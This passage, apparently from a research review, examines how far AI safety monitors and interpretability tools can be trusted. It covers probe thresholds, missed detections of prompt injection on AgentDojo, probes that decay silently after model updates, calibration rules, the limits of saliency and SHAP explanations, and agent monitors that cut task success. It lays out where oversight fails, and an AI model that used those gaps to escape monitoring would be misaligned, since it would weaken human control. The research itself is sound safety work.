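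Part of the shortfall comes from cautious thresholds. The combined monitor for high-stakes conversations raised false alarms on only 0.7% of harmless cases, far below its limit, so a looser threshold would have caught more. But on the refusal test, dropping the safety margin raised the activation monitor's detection rate only from 72% to 75%. Most of the cases it missed scored no higher than the highest-scoring harmless requests.

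Training a probe for low false-alarm rates can help, though not reliably. When Gao tried this in one exploratory run on the refusal test, detection at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81% with fewer false alarms, although the AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. A similar attempt at the 5% limit cut detection from 72% to 57%.

The widest gap appeared on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an AI agent reads. Gao ran the agent ten times on each case and used its activations to predict whether it would obey the hidden instructions. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual attempts. At the threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it raised no alarms, so it missed all 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. At the threshold meant for 10%, it caught four of them.

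At the 10% false-alarm limit, two other monitors on AgentDojo caught more than half of the harmful cases but raised false alarms on 18.7% and 20.0% of harmless ones. Gao calculated that chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 0.2% of the time, so the harmless test cases probably differed from those used to set the threshold. At the 5% limit, the text monitor raised false alarms on under 3% of harmless cases overall, but on 14% in the part of the benchmark that imitates the messaging service Slack.

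AgentDojo is weaker evidence than the other two tests because it is small. Gao had planned for at least 40 harmful cases and treats the result as insufficiently supported. Gao also didn't choose the three tests at random, so they can't show how often monitors fail in this way. But they show that a developer can't rely on AUROC to choose a monitor or predict how many harmful cases it will catch.

### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

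Gao's fourth test, on an agent that operates business software through a web browser, ended before the monitor could raise an alarm because only 23 independent harmless examples were available for setting the threshold. Limiting the false alarm rate to 5% with 95% confidence requires 59.

The number follows from a short calculation. The strictest threshold that the examples can support is the highest score among them. Suppose this threshold is too low, so that more than 5% of all harmless cases score above it. Then each example had a chance of less than 95% of scoring no higher than the threshold, yet all of them did. With m independent examples, the chance of that is at most 0.95ᵐ. For the developer to be 95% confident, this has to be 5% or less:

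0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

With 59 examples the chance is 4.9%, and with 23 it is 31%. By the same formula, a stricter limit of 1% needs 299 examples, and a limit of 0.05%, the share of traffic that Anthropic's production system flagged, needs about 6,000. The calculation covers only false alarms, so the resulting threshold may be so high that the monitor catches very little.

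The examples used to set the threshold also have to match the unit in which false alarms are counted, whether that is a step or a whole task. A 5% false-alarm rate per step becomes 40% over ten independent steps, so keeping the rate for the whole task at 5% would require about 0.5% per step. A developer can avoid guessing how the steps are related by setting the threshold using the highest score from each harmless task. Each task then counts as one example, even if it has ten steps, so 59 examples require 59 tasks.

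### Silent decay after a model update

A probe is trained on the activations of one version of a model, but companies change their models often. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, updated the models in twelve ways and retested the unchanged probes. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, did so in 43% to 54% of cases.

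Probes that detect private information were the most fragile, and those that separate unsafe requests from harmless requests that resemble them were the most stable. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information was still in the activations but in a different form.

Changes in AUROC understated how much detection worsened. Across all the updates, the median probe for high-stakes requests lost only 0.014 of AUROC, but its detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 12 percentage points.

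Even these figures don't show how a monitor performs at the threshold a company uses. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking of harmful and harmless prompts doesn't change, and neither does AUROC. But harmless prompts that used to score just below the threshold now score above it and set off alarms.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a later public version without changing the probe or threshold. They ran 18 comparisons in two phases. In the first, most updates turned a raw model into one that follows instructions. In the second, nearly all the models already followed instructions, and the researchers chose the updates by a rule fixed in advance.

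| | Comparisons | False-alarm rate at least doubled | False-alarm rate at least halved | Smaller change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phase 1 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Phase 2 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The phases also used different prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in results. The second phase is probably the better guide for a company that updates a working chatbot. A third of the updates in that phase still changed the false-alarm rate by a factor of two or more.

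The largest rise came in phase 1, when an instruction-following version of the model Mistral-7B replaced the raw one. The false-alarm rate went from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058, from 0.9170 to 0.9112. A million harmless requests would produce about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. At a nearby layer of the same model, the false-alarm rate on safe prompts that sound dangerous rose from 5% to 48%.

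After the update, the monitor also caught 79% of harmful prompts, up from 40%. But when harm is rare, each alarm is now between seven and eight times less likely to be real, because false alarms increased 15-fold while true ones only about doubled. A team that can review only a fixed number of alarms would therefore find fewer harmful prompts by the same factor, even though the monitor flags about twice as many of them.

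The one case in which the false-alarm rate fell is more worrying. When a newer instruction-following version of Mistral-7B replaced an older one, false alarms dropped by about 95%, but the detection rate also dropped from 74% to 37%, so the monitor missed more than twice as many harmful prompts. AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. The monitor would seem to have improved to anyone who saw only the alarms, because there were fewer of them and a larger share were real. A single case is little evidence of how common such failures are.

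Duan's criteria, which are based on AUROC, would have flagged none of the 18 probes after the update. Shire and Kim found that a different check works much better and needs no new labels. It estimates the new false-alarm rate by comparing the average and spread of the scores on stored harmless prompts before and after the update. In tests on many layers of the phase 1 models, it flagged 92% of the probes whose false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUROC flagged 2% of them. The new check also correctly cleared 90% of the other probes.

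The repair needs only 1,000 stored harmless prompts. The developer runs them through the updated model and sets a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In all nine phase 1 comparisons, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target. The new threshold doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. In the Mistral-7B case with the largest rise, detection was 35% at the new threshold, compared with 40% before the update.

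Setting the threshold on too few stored prompts can leave the false-alarm rate off target. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), thresholds set on 100 harmless prompts for a 5% false-alarm rate produced rates between 4% and 9% on new prompts. Duan's repair, which translates the new activations back into the old form, does not remove the need to reset the threshold. Shire and Kim found that with one version of the translation, the false-alarm rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 18 comparisons.

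Shire and Kim studied open models with at most 9 billion parameters and assumed that a developer would leave the probe and threshold unchanged. A company that retrains its probes for every release would avoid the problem. The risk is greatest for smaller organisations that build on someone else's model, because the supplier may replace it without warning.

### Calibrated alarm rules

Developers can also choose thresholds by a rule with a statistical guarantee. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. A second model scores the safety of an answer at each step as it appears, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that set off an alarm at any step, so the limit on this rate already accounts for errors adding up across steps.

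To set the threshold, the developer takes n harmless answers and counts how many of them, k, each possible threshold would flag. The rule picks the most sensitive threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the chosen limit.

With 100 answers and a 5% limit, the threshold may flag at most four, since (4 + 1)/101 is just under 5%. The extra 1 allows for the chance that new answers will score worse than the sample.

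This guarantee holds only on average. If many developers followed the rule, each with their own sample, their average false-alarm rate would be at most 5%, but some developers' rates would exceed 5%. Because the guarantee is weaker, the rule needs only 19 harmless answers for a 5% limit, so the 23 examples in Gao's browser test would have been enough. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter rule that, like Gao's, keeps the rate below the limit with high confidence. Under Gao's rule, with 100 examples and a 5% limit, the threshold can flag only one example.

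In tests on mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations, both simple rules kept false alarms within their limits. They also caught about as many failures as a more complicated method in most tests. So calibration solves part of the problem Gao identified, because it replaces a guess about the false-alarm rate with a tested bound.

The guarantee holds only if the calibration answers come from the same distribution as the answers the monitor will check in use. It can fail if users start asking different things, attackers adapt or the company updates the model. Gao's AgentDojo thresholds were guaranteed with high confidence to keep false alarms to 10%, but the rate reached nearly 20% because the new cases differed from the calibration cases. After an update, a developer can restore the guarantee by recalibrating on the new model's scores, as long as the harmless examples still resemble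 real traffic.

Another limitation is that capping the false alarm rate does not guarantee that the monitor will catch harmful content. The researchers write that the monitor is "only as good as its signal". *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the same experiments, reports that with false alarms capped at 20%, the monitor caught 99.5% of harmful answers in a dataset for which its scoring model had been specially trained. It caught only 32% of harmful conversations in another dataset, where the scoring model was a general-purpose safety classifier.

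Schirmer and colleagues compared monitors that use a separate scoring model with monitors that use the watched model's own confidence in each word it writes, which takes almost no extra computation. Under the same guarantee, with a limit of 30%, monitors using the separate model caught more than 90% of wrong solutions to mathematical problems, while those using the watched model's confidence caught about half. Limits of 20% or 30% are far too loose for an alarm that interrupts users, and both kinds of monitor would catch less at stricter limits.

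The same method can instead cap the rate of missed failures. The false-alarm rate is then not guaranteed, and it may be very high if the signal is weak. Calibration lets a developer choose which error to control, but reducing both requires a better signal.

### From error rates to harm

Laboratory tests can show that a monitor's error rates are worse than its AUROC suggests, or that the rates have changed since someone last measured them, but not whether using the monitor leaves anyone worse off than having no monitor.

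The Mistral-7B update that halved detection illustrates the difference. Suppose people working alone would catch 60% of harmful prompts, and that they deal correctly with every alarm. Before the update, the monitor caught 74%, so relaxed checking couldn't make it worse than no monitor. After the update, it caught 37%. By the condition for harmful complacency, people then had to find at least 37% of the harmful prompts the monitor missed to keep the total from falling below 60%. If they had stopped checking because the monitor used to be reliable, they would be worse off after the update than if they had never installed it.

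Shire and Kim measured how much detection fell, but not how much people still check. Gao didn't measure the burden of reviewing alarms, the harm from blocking legitimate work or the benefit of stepping in. Gao also cites a failure predictor with an AUROC of 0.94 that can lower an agent's success rate when its warnings trigger interventions.

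## Laboratory tests of approximate explanation methods

An explanation of a large model's output is harder to check than a probe's alarm. Researchers can compare the alarm with a label that marks the text as harmful or harmless, but they have no list of the true reasons for the output. Tests of explanation methods therefore use cases where researchers know at least part of the right answer, such as a model whose weights they have scrambled or a flaw they have planted.

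### What each method approximates

LIME approximates a model near a single input. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original. The weights in this sum are the explanation, and they describe the model only near that input and only as well as a weighted sum can.

SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. Let φ(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S keep their actual values and all the others vary. Adding feature i to the set changes this average by φ(S ∪ {i}) − φ(S). With m features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is the weighted average of these changes over every set S of other features:

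Sv(i) = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ φ(S ∪ {i}) − φ(S) ].

For an input with 30 features, the exact SHAP value of each feature depends on more than 500 million sets of the other features, so SHAP usually samples them. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) point out in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that it is unclear how good the estimates are, because exact values take so much computation.

A gradient map scores each pixel of an image by how much a tiny change in that pixel would change the network's output. Several variants are meant to make the map clearer. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image, integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network.

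A sparse autoencoder approximates the model's activations instead of its output. It rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of a few learned directions d, each multiplied by a strength z:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength, which keeps most strengths at zero. Each direction is called a feature. A person or a language model looks at the texts that activate a feature most and describes it in words. This description is a second approximation, since it may not fit everything that activates the feature.

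### A plausible explanation with the wrong cause

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) give a small example in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*. They trained a very simple model to sort animals into seven classes, and it correctly classed a pit viper as a reptile. They then used Anchor, a method similar to LIME that produces a rule instead of weights, to explain the classification. According to Anchor's rule, the animal was a reptile because it had no hair, milk, teeth or fins.

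A toad in the same dataset also has none of these features, but the model classes it as an amphibian, so the rule is wrong despite sounding reasonable. The researchers computed an explanation that provably holds for this model: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. The toad doesn't fit this explanation because it has legs and no tail. Someone who trusted Anchor's rule would look at hair and teeth and overlook the legs and tail.

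### Formal checks

A set of features is provably sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the model's output, whatever values the other features take. Ignatiev and colleagues find such a set by translating the whole model into logical formulas and starting with all the features. They drop one feature at a time and use a solver to check whether the remaining ones still guarantee the output. If they don't, they put the feature back. No feature in the final set can be removed without losing the guarantee.

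The study used this method to check explanations on five datasets. On two of them, more than 99% of Anchor's explanations also applied to some possible input that the model classified differently. On two others, more than 80% did. LIME's explanations had the same problem, and neither tool was consistently better.

This standard is strict because a single counterexample fails an explanation, even one describing an animal that could not exist. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) addresses this problem by adding background knowledge about how features go together. Without that knowledge, the explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchor were consistently low in correctness. A rule that holds for nearly all realistic inputs could still be useful, but its user would need to know how often it fails.

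Better sampling would not solve every problem with SHAP. Marques-Silva and Huang show that even exact Shapley values can rank a feature that is irrelevant to an output above the features that guarantee it. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when a request has at least one of three warning signs, unless the request comes from a staff account. A request from a non-staff account has no warning signs, so the monitor raises no alarm. The absence of the three signs guarantees this result whoever sent the request, so the type of account is irrelevant. But if each of the four features is equally likely to be present or absent, the account type gets the exact Shapley value that is largest in magnitude, about 0.27, compared with −0.23 for each warning sign.

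The score is calculated correctly, because Shapley values include average effects and an outsider's request is more likely on average to cause an alarm. But it is a mistake to read the score as the reason for this particular result. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the opposite error is also possible, where a feature that matters gets a score of zero.

Formal checks have so far been of little use to users of large language models. The checks require a logical description of the entire model, which is feasible for small collections of decision trees, and Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge that the amount of computation is a drawback. Larger models require less exact tests.

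### Scrambling the model

One test checks whether an explanation changes when researchers destroy what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and recomputed the saliency maps after each step. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, but maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed even when every weight was random.

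These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained model. A picture that traces the outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of why a classifier labeled an image "bird", even if the classifier has learned nothing about birds.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The bird was still visible in the map after the researchers had scrambled several layers, so a viewer could easily have mistaken the map for a genuine explanation. But the rank correlation between the new and original scores for and against the answer fell to zero almost as soon as the researchers scrambled the top layers. The scores therefore depended on the model, although this was hard to see in the map.

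In a second test, the researchers trained classifiers on images with shuffled labels. These classifiers memorised their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. For a handwritten digit, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the results of scrambling depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, the maps of a good model and a random one may both highlight it. The researchers built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. So the 2018 results show that a convincing map is poor evidence, but not that the method is useless everywhere. Passing the test is also weak evidence, because an explanation can change with the model and still be wrong.

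### Planted flaws

A more practical test is whether an explanation reveals a flaw that its user doesn't already suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted such flaws in models that estimate bone age from X-rays of hands. They added a hospital tag to every training image of children before puberty, so that a model could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. They counted a model as flawed if adding the tag to other X-rays made it switch more than 85% of them to that age group, and as sound if it switched fewer than 10%.

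The researchers then made maps of X-rays that contained the tag and compared them with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. Their similarity score was 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For the flawed model, the four gradient methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so someone who suspected that the model relied on the tag could have confirmed it. But the methods still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for the sound model, which ignored the tag, so in effect they raised false alarms.

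Someone who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to choose X-rays that contain it, and a map of an untagged X-ray can't highlight a tag. The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures how much a model relies on a concept the user chooses. It was less prone to false alarms, but it could reveal the tag only to someone who thought to test for it. When the planted flaw was a blurred background, which is harder to see, all the gradient methods performed poorly, and TCAV failed to detect the blur even when the researchers tested for it directly.

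These methods are therefore better at confirming a suspicion than at finding an unknown problem. A developer who uses them for monitoring and sees nothing odd in the explanations may wrongly conclude that the model has no shortcuts. The finding isn't settled for every method. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts, and argues that some methods may do so effectively.

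### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders avoid one limitation of TCAV, since users don't have to choose the concepts in advance. But the features an autoencoder produces may not be ones the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in two stages in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

One test trained four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. Each autoencoder was given the correct number of features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining about 71% of the variance. But three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common, and the best type found 43%, so a good reconstruction does not guarantee that the features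 are right. When all features were equally common, the best type found 99.9% of them, while the other three found almost none.

This is worrying for safety because the features a developer most wants to find, such as those linked to deception or sabotage, may be among the rarest. However, the test data were artificial, and the researchers note that the data lacked the correlations between features found in real networks.

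In the second stage, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on activations from a real language model, Gemma-2-2B. They compared normal training with three restricted versions. The first had random directions that training could not change. The second started with random directions that training could adjust only slightly. In the third, random weights determined which texts activated each feature, and training could change only the directions and how strongly a feature had to respond to count as active.

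The researchers used four common measures in the comparison. The first was the accuracy of the reconstruction. The second was interpretability, which is how well a language model can predict which texts activate a feature from the feature's description. The third, sparse probing, measures how well a single feature can identify a concept such as positive sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. The fourth, causal editing, measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

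| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal training | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept close to random ones | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random activation patterns | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's headline comparison uses the best restricted version for each measure. The best restricted version scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the normally trained version, 0.69 on probing, compared with 0.72, and 0.73 on editing, compared with 0.72. No single restricted version matched normal training on every measure.

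Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparisons on another layer and another model, with three training runs for each version. Normal training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. So training helps, but by less than the scores suggest. In the table, fixed random directions give 87% of normal training's improvement over guessing in sparse probing. With more than 73,000 features to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

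These results refute the claim that high scores on the usual measures show that a sparse autoencoder has found a model's real features, but they don't show that trained features are meaningless. The restricted versions were also less random than they sound. When the directions were fixed, training could still determine which texts activated each feature, so a description of those texts might be accurate. When slight adjustments were allowed, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. It could therefore have a similarity of up to 0.6 with some other direction, which is high in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions usually have a similarity close to zero. But raising the minimum to 0.95, which lowers that 0.6 to about 0.31, reduced the probing score only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

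### Statistical controls

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the whole field needs comparisons of this kind. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the neuroscientists had tested many small regions without correcting for the fact that some would pass by chance.

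The paper repeats the demonstration with a language model that has random weights and so has learned nothing. The model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews still contained patterns that correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove many of the correlations. The probe's result is harder to dismiss, because even random weights pass on some information about the words in a sentence. The right baseline for a claim about what a model has learned is therefore often the same model with random weights rather than chance.

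This criticism applies less to a probe used only as an alarm. It is useful if it predicts harm on new cases, whether or not the model uses the information the probe reads. The problem arises when someone takes the probe's success as evidence of the model's reasoning or of why it acted.

Several incompatible explanations may also fit the same model equally well, a deeper problem that a comparison with random weights does not solve. A network can contain several separate mechanisms that are each enough to produce the same behaviour. A researcher who finds one of them may believe that disabling it will stop the behaviour, when another mechanism would then produce it.

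Measuring instruments can also fail in ways that look like discoveries. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) describes six such failures from research on how models refuse requests. One measurement was meant to show whether a direction in the activations belonged to a group of directions linked to moral content. At the point where the model OLMo-3 decides whether to refuse, directions known to belong to the group scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the cut-off of 0.557 for random directions. A low score there therefore could not show that moral content was absent.

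Reblitz-Richardson recommends testing an instrument on a case where its target is known to be present before trusting a negative result. The six failures come from a single research programme, and each appeared in only one or two of the four models studied, so they don't show how common such errors are.

### Shortcuts in automated scoring

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers use language models to both write and grade the features' descriptions. The grades can be misleading. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures that researchers use, or could use, to grade descriptions. Suppose a neuron responds only to pets. "Dog" is too narrow a description and "animal" is too broad, so both should score lower than "pet". The researchers imitated these errors by randomly removing half of the correct labels or adding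 as many wrong ones. Only five measures reliably gave a lower score in both cases. AUROC failed because it barely penalised overly broad descriptions of rarely active neurons.

A good measure can still give a misleading grade if the test questions reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored tests from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features inside language models. In each question, a language model sees a feature's description and a short text with some words marked, and judges whether the marked words fit the description. Texts that didn't activate the feature had 3.6 marks on average and texts that did had 1.9, so the number of marks gave a clue to the answer.

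Chen wrote a rule that ignores the description and only counts the marks. When given the number of marks in the non-activating texts, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.838 for the language models, which read the descriptions. A version that wasn't given this count still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

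Chen's result shows that a high score doesn't prove that a description is good, and that researchers should report how well a rule can do without reading the description. It doesn't show that the language models used the shortcut. When Chen removed the shortcut from the questions, one model's score changed by only 0.001. Chen also found no evidence that published rankings of sparse autoencoders are wrong.

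### The case for imperfect explanations

Defenders of these methods can accept most of this evidence, because a method that fails as a general account of a model can still suggest ideas worth testing. If a feature seems to respond to deception, a researcher can look for counterexamples, or change the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The explanation is useful if it leads to the right answer faster than an unguided search, even if many of its suggestions are wrong. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

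### Why a wrong explanation may be worse than none

An engineer with no explanation for a strange output knows that the cause is unknown and may investigate several possibilities. A clear but wrong explanation can end the search early. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) warns that misleading scores can lead people to look at the wrong causes. In the X-ray example, a team shown a map highlighting the bones might release a model that relies on the hospital tag. This would be the false assurance Whitmeyer's model describes, in which people read too much into a weak signal.

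The laboratory tests can't prove that approximate explanations make decisions worse, because they check whether explanations are true to the model, not how people or AI agents decide with and without them. Measuring the harm requires a group that works without explanations, as in AuditBench and Pando, which test AI agents, or in trials with human users. One early trial suggests the opposite effect. When Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues gave people a flawed model without warning them about possible shortcuts, people's median rating for using it was 3 out of 5 with explanations and 4 without.

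## Experiments on AI agents with and without a monitor

It is easy to test the effect of a monitor on AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as web search or a code editor. Unlike a person, an agent can repeat a task with and without the monitor and have no memory of its first attempt. Comparing the two outcomes for each task shows how many failures the monitor prevented and how many successes it turned into failures.

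### Interrupting agents in mid-task

A predictor can be accurate and still do harm when a system acts on it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read an agent's steps so far and predict whether the task would fail. On tasks it had not seen, this monitor had an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or let the action stand and added a warning that the task might fail. The system could interrupt each task up to three times.

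The researchers tested three agents on 100 questions that require combining several facts (HotPotQA), 30 harder research tasks (GAIA) and 202 simulated household chores (ALFWorld). They tried the two kinds of interruption with and without a correction for overconfidence in the monitor's predictions, for a total of four versions.

| Tasks | Agent | Success without monitor | Success with monitor, worst version | Success with monitor, best version |
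|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7% | 54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7% | 70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7% | 38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% | 31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2% | 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9% | 8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4% | 15.8% |
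| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3% | 16.6% |

On HotPotQA, even the best version of the monitor cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate by about 26 percentage points, while GLM-4.7's hardly changed. No version did better than having no monitor on HotPotQA or GAIA. The smaller losses on GAIA are uncertain because it has only 30 tasks.

On HotPotQA, the damage came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. One question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* is in the film *Scream 2*. Qwen-3-8B had the answer immediately, but the monitor interrupted it and it began to search instead. The search set off another alarm, and the agent eventually ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax-M2.1, the share of HotPotQA questions left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

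None of the six thresholds the researchers tried for Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA matched the 57% success rate without a monitor. The best reached 54%. At its original threshold, the monitor gave 51%, and interrupting equally often but at random gave 49%. So most of the harm came from the interruptions themselves rather than their timing.

A perfect predictor would not have helped much either. Interrupting only the runs that were going to fail would raise success on HotPotQA by an estimated 4 to 8 points. Running every task twice and always picking the better result would raise it by 7 to 11 points. Both estimates are upper limits, since no real system predicts or picks perfectly.

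Some monitors cause much less disruption. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) describes one that checks a model's reasoning for errors, including those that attackers induce. GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems was 91.6% both with and without the monitor. On a general knowledge test, accuracy with the monitor rose from 82.3% to 82.7% for GPT-4o and fell from 85.0% to 82.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

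### When recoveries outweigh disruptions

Whether interruptions help depends on how often the agent fails without them. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without the monitor, r the share of those failures that become successes with it, and d the share of successes that become failures. The monitor then changes the success rate by

p × r − (1 − p) × d.

This is positive when pr is larger than d − pd. Adding pd to both sides gives p(r + d) > d, so the monitor helps only when

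p > d / (r + d).

In one HotPotQA run of 100 tasks, Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 58 without the monitor. The monitor turned 11 of these successes into failures (d = 19%) and 7 of the 42 failures into successes (r = 17%). At these rates, the break-even failure rate was about 53%. The agent's failure rate without the monitor was 42%, below break-even, and it succeeded on four fewer tasks with the monitor.

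ALFWorld is the opposite case, because the agents usually fail. In a pilot with 50 tasks, Vasudev and colleagues estimated that the monitor rescued about 12% of Qwen-3-8B's failures and spoiled about 56% of its successes, which gives a break-even failure rate of about 82%. The agent failed about 89% of the time, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. On all 202 tasks, the best version of the monitor raised success by 2.8 percentage points. The monitor helped even though it spoiled more than half of the successes, because the agent rarely succeeded without it.

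The researchers recommend a pilot like this before any deployment. A developer runs 50 to 100 tasks with and without the monitor, estimates p, r and d, and turns on the monitor only if p exceeds the break-even point by a safe margin.

This test is easy to run and measures the right thing, but the formula adds nothing to the pilot's result. Within the pilot, p exceeds d/(r + d) exactly when the monitor rescues more tasks than it spoils, which the developer can count directly. The formula is more useful for predicting what would happen if the agent became more or less reliable while r and d stayed about the same. But r and d may change, since both differ between agents and kinds of task. Small pilots can also give imprecise estimates. In the ALFWorld pilot, the agent succeeded on only about 5 of the 50 tasks in each run, so the estimate of d depends on very few cases.

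The formula also weights failures and successes equally, which is reasonable for trivia questions but not for safety. If preventing one failure is worth k successes, the break-even point falls to d/(kr + d). In the HotPotQA run above, the monitor would have been worthwhile if each rescued task had mattered at least 1.6 times as much as each spoiled one. But seriously unsafe actions are much rarer than wrong answers. If only one run in 1,000 were unsafe, and r and d were unchanged, preventing one unsafe run would have to be worth about 1,140 successful tasks, which it easily could be if the action were catastrophic. These experiments therefore show how much ordinary work a monitor can spoil, but not whether a monitor for dangerous behaviour would be worth that loss.

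### What happens after an alarm

The same alarm can help or harm depending on how the system responds to it. Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning on HotPotQA with a more specific one written by the agent's own language model. Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 50% to 54%, still below its 57% without a monitor, and MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 37% to 25%.

*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a monitor that checks an agent's requests to its tools. Compared with generic feedback, specific feedback cut the rate of wrongly blocked requests by more than two-thirds, to 2.9%, and raised the share of tasks completed to 22.1%. On unfamiliar kinds of task, the agent completed only about 2%, whatever feedback it received.

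A monitor can also withhold suspicious answers. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested a set of simple rules that does this, taking about 7 microseconds to check a run. The rules reduced the number of wrong answers, but no more than withholding the same number of answers at random. Any monitor that withholds answers will let fewer wrong ones through, so comparing it with no monitor can make a useless monitor look good. Comparing it with random withholding is a fairer test of whether its alarms carry any information.

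Stopping runs early can save money but lose correct solutions. In *Learn then Bet* (2026), a monitor that stopped unpromising runs of a small coding agent reduced token use by 34% and raised the share of finished runs that were correct from 18.3% to 21.6%. But it also stopped 13.6% of the runs that would have succeeded (its false-alarm rate), leaving 19 correct solutions for every 22 produced without it. The monitor would still be worthwhile if the developer could use the saved tokens to produce more than three further correct solutions for every 22.

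Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, made a more exact comparison using simulated robot arms. They saved the state of the simulation at many points in each task, then restarted it from there with different responses to an alarm. They also calculated the effect of stopping the robot and starting the task again. A correct alarm saves the time the robot would have wasted on a failing attempt, while a false one costs a reset and another attempt. The highest false-alarm rate at which stopping still pays is

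[p / (1 − p)] × (average saving per failure / extra cost per false alarm).

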